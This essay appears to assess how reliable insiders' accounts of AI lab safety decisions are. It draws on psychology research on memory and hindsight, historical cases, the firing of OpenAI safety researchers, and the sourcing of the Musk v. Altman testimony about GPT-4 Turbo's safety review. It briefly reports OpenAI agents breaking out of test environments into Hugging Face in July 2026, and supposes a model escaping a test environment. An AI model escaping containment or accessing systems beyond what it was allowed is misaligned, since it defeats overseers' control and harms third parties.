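Both sides agree that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal. Its spokeswoman said this was not the sole reason for the firings, which implies that it was one of the reasons. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, although OpenAI may have objected to how she used the access.

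Comparing the researchers' treatment with that of other employees would help show why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI knew that product engineers used them with outsiders and did nothing, its explanation for the firings becomes less likely. If it fired a product engineer for the same conduct, the researchers' explanation becomes less likely. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also claim in their letter that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny this.

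OpenAI has the most useful records, which are its investigators' findings and the policies that applied at the time. Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which an employer might do whether its reasons were good or bad. The answer may also differ between researchers, since OpenAI seems to have given Wang a different reason from the one it gave the other two.

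People who distrust OpenAI point to earlier cases. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, though he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Several such disputes are more suspicious than one, but an outsider can't treat them as proven retaliation while the facts of each are disputed.

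### How fear would change later interviews

Current employees have reason to be more cautious whichever account is true. If the three researchers are right, people can lose their jobs for raising concerns. If OpenAI is right, staff have still seen that contact with an outside researcher can lead to a search of their phones. Korbak, who has a stake in the dispute, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

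Korbak wrote publicly before the dismissals that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. According to thezvi, people at OpenAI offered no comment after the dismissals. Their silence doesn't show whether they accept the company's explanation.

If witnesses are afraid to speak, the researcher will hear fewer reports and learn less from each silence. In the earlier worked example, suppose fear halves the witness's probability of reporting an overruled objection, from 0.6 to 0.3 if there was one and from 0.1 to 0.05 if there was not. A report is still six times as likely if the objection happened, so it still raises the researcher's belief from 0.30 to 0.72. But if the witness mentions no objection, the belief falls only to 0.24, rather than to 0.16 as it would without fear.

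Fear may not reduce true and false reports equally. Someone with a document to prove her story may be more willing to take the risk than someone with a vague memory, or less willing because the document could identify her. Researchers should at least record whether they interviewed someone at OpenAI before or after October 2026. If complaints become rarer afterwards, the company may have improved, or its staff may be afraid.

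### What speakers have to gain or lose

One interview seldom has much effect on a lab's value, though a safety scandal may lower it. Employees have more reason to worry about their unvested shares, or about whether the lab will help them sell shares that don't trade on a stock exchange. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled how retaliation law treats unvested equity, and that the federal bill does not protect an employee's visa. A reassuring account from someone in this position is weak evidence, while a critical one deserves more weight because giving it could put their shares or visa at risk.

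Former staff who join a rival may benefit if their old employer looks careless. Those who go into advocacy may come to depend on an audience that expects warnings, though many choose advocacy because of what they saw at a lab. An interviewer can ask what they said before they changed jobs. For example, a job offer in September can't explain why an engineer objected to a launch in a message she sent in March.

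Parties to a lawsuit have reason to describe events in ways that support their case. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that when Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company pointed out that he was a direct competitor through xAI. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but not to assume they are false. People who may end up in court often speak just as carefully before anyone has sued.

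Spokespeople present the company's agreed position and may know only what colleagues have told them, so a spokesperson and an executive who give the same explanation are unlikely to be independent sources. A spokesperson's specific statements can still be valuable, especially concessions.

Outside evaluators also have interests to protect, because they depend on labs for access. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from a later pilot project. METR also declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have had nothing useful to say, but a group in its position also has reason to avoid a quarrel.

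### What anonymity gains and costs

Anonymity makes it safer for people to criticise an employer when they hold its shares or need a reference from it. It also removes some reasons to exaggerate, since an anonymous quotation can't make the speaker famous. But anonymous speakers have less to lose by telling a false story, and readers can't check whether they attended the meetings they describe or now work for a rival. Two articles that each cite an anonymous employee may also be citing the same person.

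Withholding an interviewee's name from readers may not hide it from the employer, because messages on the interviewee's phone can reveal the contact with the researcher. Disappearing messages reduce that risk, but they also destroy a record that could later show what the employee did and did not share. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them.

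The details that make an account easiest to check can also expose the person who gave it. If an interviewee mentions a memo that went to four people, the researcher can ask the other three about it, but the lab can also narrow the source to those four. The researcher could leave out the number of recipients and report only that two recipients confirmed it. Even then, asking the second recipient reveals that someone has talked.

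Researchers who have privately checked identities can partly make up for withholding names by publishing how each person knew about the decision. "Two people who attended the meeting" protects the speakers fairly well if a dozen people were there, and it tells readers much more than "two people familiar with the matter". If only three people attended, the researcher may have to use the vaguer description.

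## Memory and reconstruction after the event

A former employee who is free to speak and wants to tell the truth can still describe a decision wrongly, because she is recalling it months or years later and knows how it turned out. Her account may be a post hoc reconstruction, shaped by what she learned, felt or wanted afterwards.

Suppose a tester asked for another week before a launch that later went badly. She may have forgotten who else was at the meeting. Hindsight bias may make her remember being surer of the danger than she was. She may sincerely say that a test result prompted her request, when a colleague's nervousness influenced her more. Or she and her former colleagues may have changed the story, on purpose or by retelling it to one another until their versions matched. These four processes need different remedies. For example, an old email can show who was at the meeting but may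 not show why she wanted the week.

### Forgetting

Widner cites research by Bradburn and colleagues, which found that people could not recall about 20 percent of critical details after one year and 60 percent after five. If that pattern holds, someone interviewed in late 2026 about the GPT-4o launch of May 2024 would already have forgotten a lot.

People better remember events that seemed important at the time, and they may remember a success that others praised longer than a failure. This makes some safety decisions hard to study through interviews, because they seemed minor when people made them. An engineer may remember the day a flagship model launched but not the day her team dropped an optional test, which nobody thought about again until the model misbehaved.

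Stress makes the order of events harder to recall. Widner describes an interviewee who had worked on a disaster response. The interviewee's words "tumbled out", and the interviewer had to piece together the order of events. Lab staff may similarly remember vivid scenes from a frantic launch week in the wrong order.

Forgetting does little harm if the interviewee says "I don't remember", but it does more harm if she fills the gap with a guess and mistakes it for a memory.

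### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. In the first, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting how the war ended, each with a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. The table shows the average answers from one set of students, with 20 people in each group.

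| Ending | Estimate by students who were told no ending | Estimate by students who were told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had won. An email about a weak safety filter could likewise seem much more important after a scandal than after a quiet launch.

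In the second experiment, 80 students read the endings but were told to answer as they would have without them. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who had never seen it. In the third, 94 students guessed how others had answered without knowing the ending, and knowing it themselves raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An interviewer therefore can't remove the bias by saying "forget what happened next". Someone who knows that a launch failed may also overestimate how well the executive who approved it could have foreseen the failure.

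Fischhoff's study with Beyth is the closest to an interview. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

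These effects are consistent but moderate. In the first experiment, only about 2 percent of the students who were told an outcome called it certain. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, on average. If a tester's memory shifted by the same amount, she would remember a 10 percent chance of serious failure as 18 percent. Hindsight bias could easily turn slight unease into real concern, but it is a poor explanation for a detailed memory of sending a memo that never existed.

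Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the design in which people try to ignore the outcome. The atlas records the other two as failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures give more reason to doubt the exact size of the effect than its existence.

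Staff can be right to change their views after seeing an outcome. If a model breaks out of a test environment, the people who built the environment should conclude that it was weaker than they thought. They are mistaken only if they come to believe that they knew this beforehand.

### Explaining one's own choices

People can also misreport why they did something only minutes earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often can't observe what influenced their choices, so they name a cause that seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

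In an older experiment by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. One of them, a psychology professor, credited a mental picture of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the helpful one, and all of them credited the useless hint.

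People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 90 students watch a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Of those who heard the saw, 55 percent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings. An executive could similarly say she approved a launch because of a risk report when she would have approved it anyway.

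Nisbett and Wilson admit that they deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they were themselves no better than their participants at predicting what would influence people. They expect self-reports to be accurate when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. A deadline promised to customers is both, so an executive who says it drove her decision may be right. But she might say the same if the deadline had made no difference.

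In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, yet they consistently denied that the others had influenced them. An employee who kept quiet about a safety problem in a crowded meeting might also deny that her colleagues' silence affected her. She might be unaware of their influence, or might not want to admit that something so trivial swayed her on a serious matter.

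Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that people give inaccurate reports when asked about information they never paid attention to. A shopper who did not think about where the stockings lay has no memory of their position influencing her, so she has to infer a reason for her choice. People are much more reliable when reporting thoughts they actually had, especially if asked immediately and specifically. In one learning experiment the paper cites, people's descriptions of how they chose their answers accounted for more than 90 percent of those answers.

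The form of the question matters too. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person who says yes when asked whether she broke a problem into smaller steps may only be guessing. If she immediately describes particular steps that fit the problem, she is much more likely to be remembering. At a lab, "Which other dates did you consider?" is harder to answer without a real memory than "Did you consider delaying the launch?"

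Interviewees pressed for an answer they don't know may invent one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he did not know, but when they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the real signals. Routine decisions carry a similar risk, because people have less to report about a process that repetition has made automatic. A reviewer approving her fiftieth minor update may have had no conscious reasons to report.

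Both articles accept that people often infer the causes of their own behaviour, so they disagree less than they seem to. An executive may well remember thinking about customers when she approved a launch, but she may be no better than a colleague at judging whether that thought changed her decision.

### Chief executives asked about their own strategy

Most of these experiments involved students or shoppers making choices that meant little to them. Executives know their firms well and spend months on important decisions, so their memories of those decisions might be better. Researchers who study company strategy often rely on such memories. Huber and Power (1985), in *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, complained that this practice had received little critical review.

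Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. The later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones in 58 percent of cases. The errors seemed to follow a pattern, and Golden suggested that the executives either misremembered or were trying to present their past behaviour in a good light.

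Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined his study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argue that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure that produces them is reliable and valid. The dispute is partly about how much of the disagreement between earlier and later accounts came from memory and how much from the questions. If a questionnaire put a quarter of executives in the wrong category even when they remembered perfectly, about a quarter of the later accounts would disagree with correct earlier ones without any failure of memory.

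Golden had described the earlier reports as validated, so they are harder to blame for the mismatch, but the later answers could still have been poorly measured. In *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (1997), he replied that his critics had not fully represented important parts of his research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. He also denied that his findings had made researchers abandon retrospective data, and suggested that researchers had perhaps become more careful with it.

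Golden's 58 percent is not a general error rate for executives, because a firm's strategy is a broad label that people can apply differently from one year to the next. The result gives more reason to doubt answers to questions such as "How cautious was your lab in 2024?" than answers to questions about specific facts, such as who signed the release form or how many days passed between the final test and a launch.

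### Watergate

John Dean, President Nixon's former White House counsel, testified to a Senate committee in June 1973 about the cover-up of the Watergate break-in. He described dozens of conversations in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had been recording his meetings. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the transcripts of two of these conversations with Dean's testimony about them.

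Dean's account of the meeting on September 15, 1972, was mostly wrong about what people had said. He remembered that Nixon opened by praising his work and that he replied he could not take the credit. The transcript contains no such exchange, though Nixon did compliment him later in the meeting. Dean also remembered warning that the cover-up might one day unravel, but he actually told Nixon that nothing would "come crashing down to our surprise".

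Dean better recalled the meeting of March 21, 1973, when he warned Nixon of a "cancer" on the presidency. He had prepared what he would say that morning, and his testimony gave the substance of it fairly accurately. But he testified that a discussion from that meeting, about finding a million dollars for the burglars, had taken place at a meeting eight days earlier.

Neisser concluded that Dean was right about what mattered most: Nixon knew of the cover-up and supported it. Dean was often wrong about the wording and timing, and he tended to give himself a larger or more creditable role. Neisser suggested that an apparent memory of one conversation can combine several similar ones. A safety researcher who raised the same worry at four weekly meetings might sincerely describe a single dramatic confrontation. Minutes showing that no such confrontation took place would disprove her account of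 the meeting but not her claim to have objected.

### The Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings with advisers about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote a memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, which presents Robert as an early opponent of a surprise air strike. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared participants' accounts with the recordings and found that Robert had often been among the more aggressive advisers. On the first day, Robert wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an attack.

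Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis is right about the broad course of events, including the choice of a naval blockade over an immediate strike. It is least reliable about his own role, perhaps because he was a politician with a reputation to protect rather than because he misremembered. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Theodore Sorensen, who had been President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited the book to remove a passage showing that the United States had explicitly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. He removed it because the deal was still secret.

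Bruce Allyn, James Blight and David Welch drew on the memories of Soviet participants to revise the history of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Mark Kramer objected in *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis: Should We Swallow Oral History?* (1990). He argued that some of the witnesses had not been in a position to know what they claimed and that historians needed documents to check them. Blight, Allyn and Welch defended using testimony alongside documents and other witnesses' accounts. Most Soviet records were closed at the time, so waiting for them would have left many questions unasked while the witnesses grew old.

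At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, revealed that the forces there had short-range nuclear weapons during the missile crisis. He also said that the local commander had been free to use them against an American invasion without asking Moscow. Soviet documents confirmed that the weapons were there, but showed that during the crisis Moscow ordered the commander not to use them without its permission. Gribkov's testimony may have told Western historians about the weapons much sooner than they would otherwise have learned of them, but without the documents they might have gone on believing him about who had authority to fire them. Lab staff can misremember who had authority just as easily, since a safety team may be free to delay a launch one month and only to advise on it the next.

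### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold forecast for the morning. They feared that the cold would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence during a conference call. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and reversed the advice.

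No recording of the call exists, but participants agreed on this sequence, and the charts Thiokol sent to NASA and the approval it signed support their account. Later knowledge did distort how people explained the decision. After the disaster, many people came to believe that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 Challenger launch as a case of misconduct. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she compared interviews and testimony with years of engineering records. She found that some of what she had first taken for rule-breaking, such as the "waivers" that allowed flights to continue, was part of NASA's official procedure. Engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights and had repeatedly judged the risk acceptable, a gradual process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".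 Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had supported earlier flights.

Nobody recorded the call, so Vaughan's book is a weaker test of individual memory than Neisser's article. It is better evidence of how a disaster changes how people interpret earlier events. Each earlier decision to fly looks reckless to someone who knows about the explosion, but the people who made those decisions had watched the previous shuttle return safely.

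The records also show that some witnesses' concerns were not the product of hindsight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a July 1985 memo, six months before the Challenger explosion, that the seal problem could cost lives.

### How later events change accounts of AI safety decisions

After a launch that goes well, hindsight bias should make the testing seem more adequate than it did at the time. The representative of OpenAI's preparedness team who said that one week had been enough to test GPT-4o was speaking when no catastrophe had followed the launch. He may have thought the same during the tests, and a message from that week could show it. The people who complained about the pressure also spoke when no catastrophe had followed, so hindsight about a disaster can't explain their criticism, which makes it somewhat more credible.

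A scandal can make staff remember a decision as riskier than it seemed at the time. OpenAI staff who worked on test environments before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 now know that the isolation could fail. Some may have worried about this beforehand, but others will find it hard to recall how safe the environments seemed in June. They have probably also read about the incident, and may mistake details from a published report for their own memories.

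The earlier method of weighing evidence can show how knowing the outcome weakens testimony, again with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a tester was seriously worried before a launch. If the tester was worried, she would say so with probability 0.8. If she wasn't, she would wrongly say she was with probability 0.1 after a quiet launch and 0.4 after a scandal. Her claim to have been worried raises the researcher's belief to 0.77 after the quiet launch but only to 0.46 after the scandal. Interviewing ten of her colleagues would not remove the bias, because they also know about the scandal, which pushes their memories in the same direction.

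People who resign need to explain their decision to friends, new employers and perhaps reporters. As they retell it, they can come to see incidents that fit the explanation as steps towards leaving, and leave out months when they were content. People who stay may forget how close they came to resigning. An interviewer should therefore ask those who left what they liked about the lab a year before they resigned, and ask those who stayed when they last considered leaving.

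Arguing in public can change both what people think and what they remember having thought. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion as their old one. Staff who have publicly attacked or defended Anthropic's changed pause pledge could make the same mistake. So could witnesses in Musk v. Altman, who testified after years of public dispute over OpenAI's history.

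### Interviewing early

Interviewing people sooner should reduce forgetting. The Bradburn figures support this, and Ericsson and Simon found that people gave more informative reports immediately after a task. Interviewing people before the outcome is known also avoids hindsight bias. But early interviews do much less to make people's explanations of their own choices accurate, since the people choosing stockings were wrong about their reasons within moments of choosing.

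Lab staff remember a decision best soon after it is made, but they may be least candid then because they still work at the lab. A researcher could record an interview at that point and agree to keep it closed for several years, though a court could override that agreement. Boston College told former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their interviews closed until they died, but American courts ordered it to hand some of the recordings to the police.

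Writing predictions down is an easier safeguard. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect errors in how people remembered their predictions about Nixon's trips only because they had the original estimates. If a lab asked its testers before each launch to write down the probability of a serious incident, nobody would later have to rely on the testers' memory of how worried they had been. A former employee may have recorded a prediction without meaning to, for example in a message giving a friend the odds that a launch would go wrong.

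### Asking about concrete events

Questions work better when they take the speaker back to a particular moment. Widner compares two interviews from late 2015 about the US military's help during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia. One person, when asked how useful the military had been, called its action "irrelevant" because the epidemic had ended before the military's treatment centres were ready. In the other interview, the interviewer first took the speaker back to August and September 2014, when the outbreak was escalating. The speaker recalled forecasts of over a million infections, for which the military had prepared, and said its presence had reassured the public.

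The two answers came from different people, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, only the second answer includes what decision-makers expected at the time. Widner warns that a date alone seldom helps, since few people can recall what they were doing in a given August. "The week after the staff party" may work better than "the second week of May".

An interviewer can also ask how things might have gone differently. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. After a failed launch, the interviewer could ask a tester what had made success seem likely. She may then recall reassuring evidence that the failure had made her forget.

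Return interviews also help, because people often remember more after the first conversation. Widner recommends them especially for people who worked through a crisis, but warns that interviewees may embellish their stories between sessions. The researcher should keep both versions and ask what brought any new detail to mind.

### Using documents as prompts

Dated documents can correct the order of events and remind people of details they could not recall unaided, but they can also distort what people remember. If an interviewer begins by showing a tester an email that reads "everyone is alarmed", the tester may remember being alarmed even if she wasn't. It is safer to ask for her own account first, then show her the email and ask whether it changes that account. The interviewer can then report what the tester remembered unaided separately from what she added after reading the email.

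Newspapers are a riskier prompt for memory. Dean prepared his testimony with the help of press clippings, which reported each day's events but not what Nixon had said in private. An interviewer should therefore ask what a former lab employee has read to prepare.

Even people's own notes leave things out. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Wilson in which people learned to sort items and wrote down their rules. A week later, Wilson asked them to sort the items again from their written rules, and asked strangers to do the same. The writers' new choices were closer to the strangers' choices than to their own original ones, although agreement was high overall. The writers had evidently known something at the time that they did not write down and could not fully recover. An engineer who rereads her launch memo two years later may likewise interpret it much as an outsider would.

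### Bringing participants and historians together

Blight and his colleagues developed a method they call critical oral history to study events such as the missile crisis. Former decision-makers from opposing sides meet with historians who know the documents, and everyone can question everyone else. Sorensen's admission about the memoir and Gribkov's disclosure about the weapons both came from such meetings. People who knew different parts of what happened could challenge one another immediately, which is difficult in separate interviews.

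The evidence for this method consists mainly of such successes. Nobody can rerun the Havana conference as private interviews to see which format would have produced fewer errors, and Gribkov's mistake about authority shows that an expert audience does not guarantee accuracy. Participants may also defer to the most senior person present or adopt a colleague's confident version as their own memory. A researcher studying a lab decision should interview each person alone before any joint session and keep those first accounts, so that if participants agree in the session, the researcher can check whether they already agreed beforehand.

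## Interview accounts checked against testimony and records at OpenAI

The trial in Musk v. Altman, which began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what OpenAI insiders had told reporters with sworn testimony and internal documents. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed the suit in 2024. He accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

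Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and took him back within a week, after much of the staff threatened to leave. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, accused Altman of wrongly telling her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. The accusation is specific enough to check, and the press reported it long before anyone testified about it in court.

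### What reporters published before the trial

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Toner knew first-hand what the executives had shown the board. But Altman's conversation about the safety review was with Murati, so Toner could only repeat what others had told her about it.

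The reporter Keach Hagey gave much more detail in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from her book about Altman. She had interviewed dozens of insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The excerpt identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model didn't need the review, but OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said that.

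The lawyer was Jason Kwon. It is unclear from the summary whether he denied it to Hagey or only to Murati. If he told Hagey himself, she had a second person with first-hand knowledge, but if he told only Murati and she told others, the whole story could still come from Murati.

In 2025, thezvi inferred from the content of Hagey's story that Murati was a key source for many of the complaints against Altman, and presumably for the story too. The directors had said little about why they fired Altman, which Hagey attributed largely to their wish to protect Murati. As a result, outsiders couldn't tell how many of the complaints came from one person.

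In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, they drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They also spoke to Altman. The profile covered much more than the safety board. In a podcast about it, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) also discuss possible fraud and Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

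Only Altman, Murati and Kwon took part in the conversations at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo story, so a hundred interviews support it less than the number suggests. Anyone else could only supply a document or describe how truthful the three usually were. Other interviewees might also have read Hagey's version a year earlier. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker for the name of the model, although Hagey had published it first.

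### Murati's sworn account

The jury watched Murati's video deposition on May 6, 2026. Peters reports that a lawyer asked whether Altman, as she understood it, had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No". She had checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman, and what the two men were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

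This confirms the core of Hagey's report, and Murati now vouched for it by name and under penalty of perjury. She also said how the episode ended, which other versions had left out. In his summary of Hagey's excerpt, thezvi defended "the decision not to go through the safety board" as "not crazy", as though OpenAI had skipped the review.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo may have made the same mistake in court the day after the jury heard Murati. While questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer had no knowledge of the release. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour to give opinions on facts it hoped to prove. Someone who read only his answer could mistake Molo's assumption for a finding.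 If Murati is right, the review did take place, after Altman gave her a false reason for skipping it.

Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her. That Altman lied is an inference, and the mismatch has other possible explanations. Kwon may have given the two of them different answers, Altman may have turned a hedged legal opinion, such as "the policy doesn't strictly require it", into a clear yes, or he may have been thinking of another model. Murati's "No" fits an honest mistake as well as a lie, although she evidently thought it was more than a mistake. She also testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

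She has an interest in the matter because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But rivalry can't explain the complaints she made about Altman's management while she still worked for him. The Standard reports that in a September 2022 memo, released by the court, she told him that "constant panic" around projects and goals was causing "chaos and churn". She wrote the memo more than a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, so it is not evidence about the legal department.

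Murati's conduct during the firing is harder to interpret. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that by some accounts she supplied much of the material that led to Altman's removal, yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Murati explained that OpenAI was about to fall apart and the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. She could have believed that Altman misled people and still preferred his return to the collapse of the company. Her admission that she wanted him back did not help Musk, which makes her seem a less partisan witness.

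Most people know Murati's testimony only through press reports, which add errors. The Khaleej Times reported that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the same words to Musk. The version about Altman fits her 2022 memo and the rest of her evidence, so Bloomberg's is probably a mistake, but a researcher should quote from the recording or transcript. Some articles also repeat earlier ones without adding evidence. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), for example, took its account of the safety board claim from Peters's article.

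### What Kwon and Altman said

Murati's testimony about Kwon is second-hand evidence of what he thought. She can testify to what he told her, but not to what he had told Altman beforehand. Kwon could say whether he discussed the review with Altman and, if so, whether he gave a firm answer. He was still OpenAI's chief strategy officer when the court heard her deposition. A statement from him that Altman had misrepresented his advice would therefore be against his interest, which would make it stronger evidence than a statement that there had been a misunderstanding.

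Altman defended his honesty in general terms, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Standard. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of "character assassination". Altman's remark is almost no evidence about his conversation with Murati, since he would presumably say this whatever he had told her. An interviewer would do better to ask him what Kwon said, when, and whether it was in writing.

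### How much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist and a director, looked like an important second source. In autumn 2023 he sent a 52-page memo to three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and one section said Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the safety review. On October 1, 2025, nearly two years after the firing, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about the memo. A partial transcript, *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*, shows where his information came from.

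Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that she supplied every one in the section on the safety board. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever said he got this from Murati and believed it.

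Other accusations had passed through more people. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had essentially lost an earlier job at the payments company Stripe. He testified that it had not occurred to him to check this with Brockman.

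Sutskever said that he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but his idea of how well he knew the facts had changed. In 2023 he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, and by 2025 he realised that he had only heard about it. If a reporter had interviewed him in the week of the firing, he would probably have described the episode with complete confidence. He was a co-founder and a director, and he would have been sincere. The reporter would have discovered the problem only by asking how he knew.

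The screenshots may still be good evidence, depending on whose words they contain. A message in which Kwon told Murati that he had never cleared the model would be a contemporaneous record of Kwon's position. A message in which Murati told a colleague about it would be an early version of her own account. The directors had also asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he already thought that Altman should go. The messages he collected could all be authentic and still leave out ones that would make Altman look better.

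The table traces how each person or publication came to have the GPT-4 Turbo story.

| Who gave the account | How they knew | What they could add to Murati's word |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Spoke to Altman and to Kwon | – |
| Sutskever | Murati told him and supplied screenshots | Any screenshot containing Altman's or Kwon's own words |
| Toner and the other independent directors | Sutskever's memo and conversations with Murati | Proof that she made the accusation in 2023 |
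| Hagey | Interviews with insiders, probably including Murati | Kwon's denial, if he gave it to her directly |
| Farrow and Marantz | Interviews and internal documents | Any document written by Altman or Kwon |
| Schizer | Musk's lawyer asked him to assume a version of it | Nothing |

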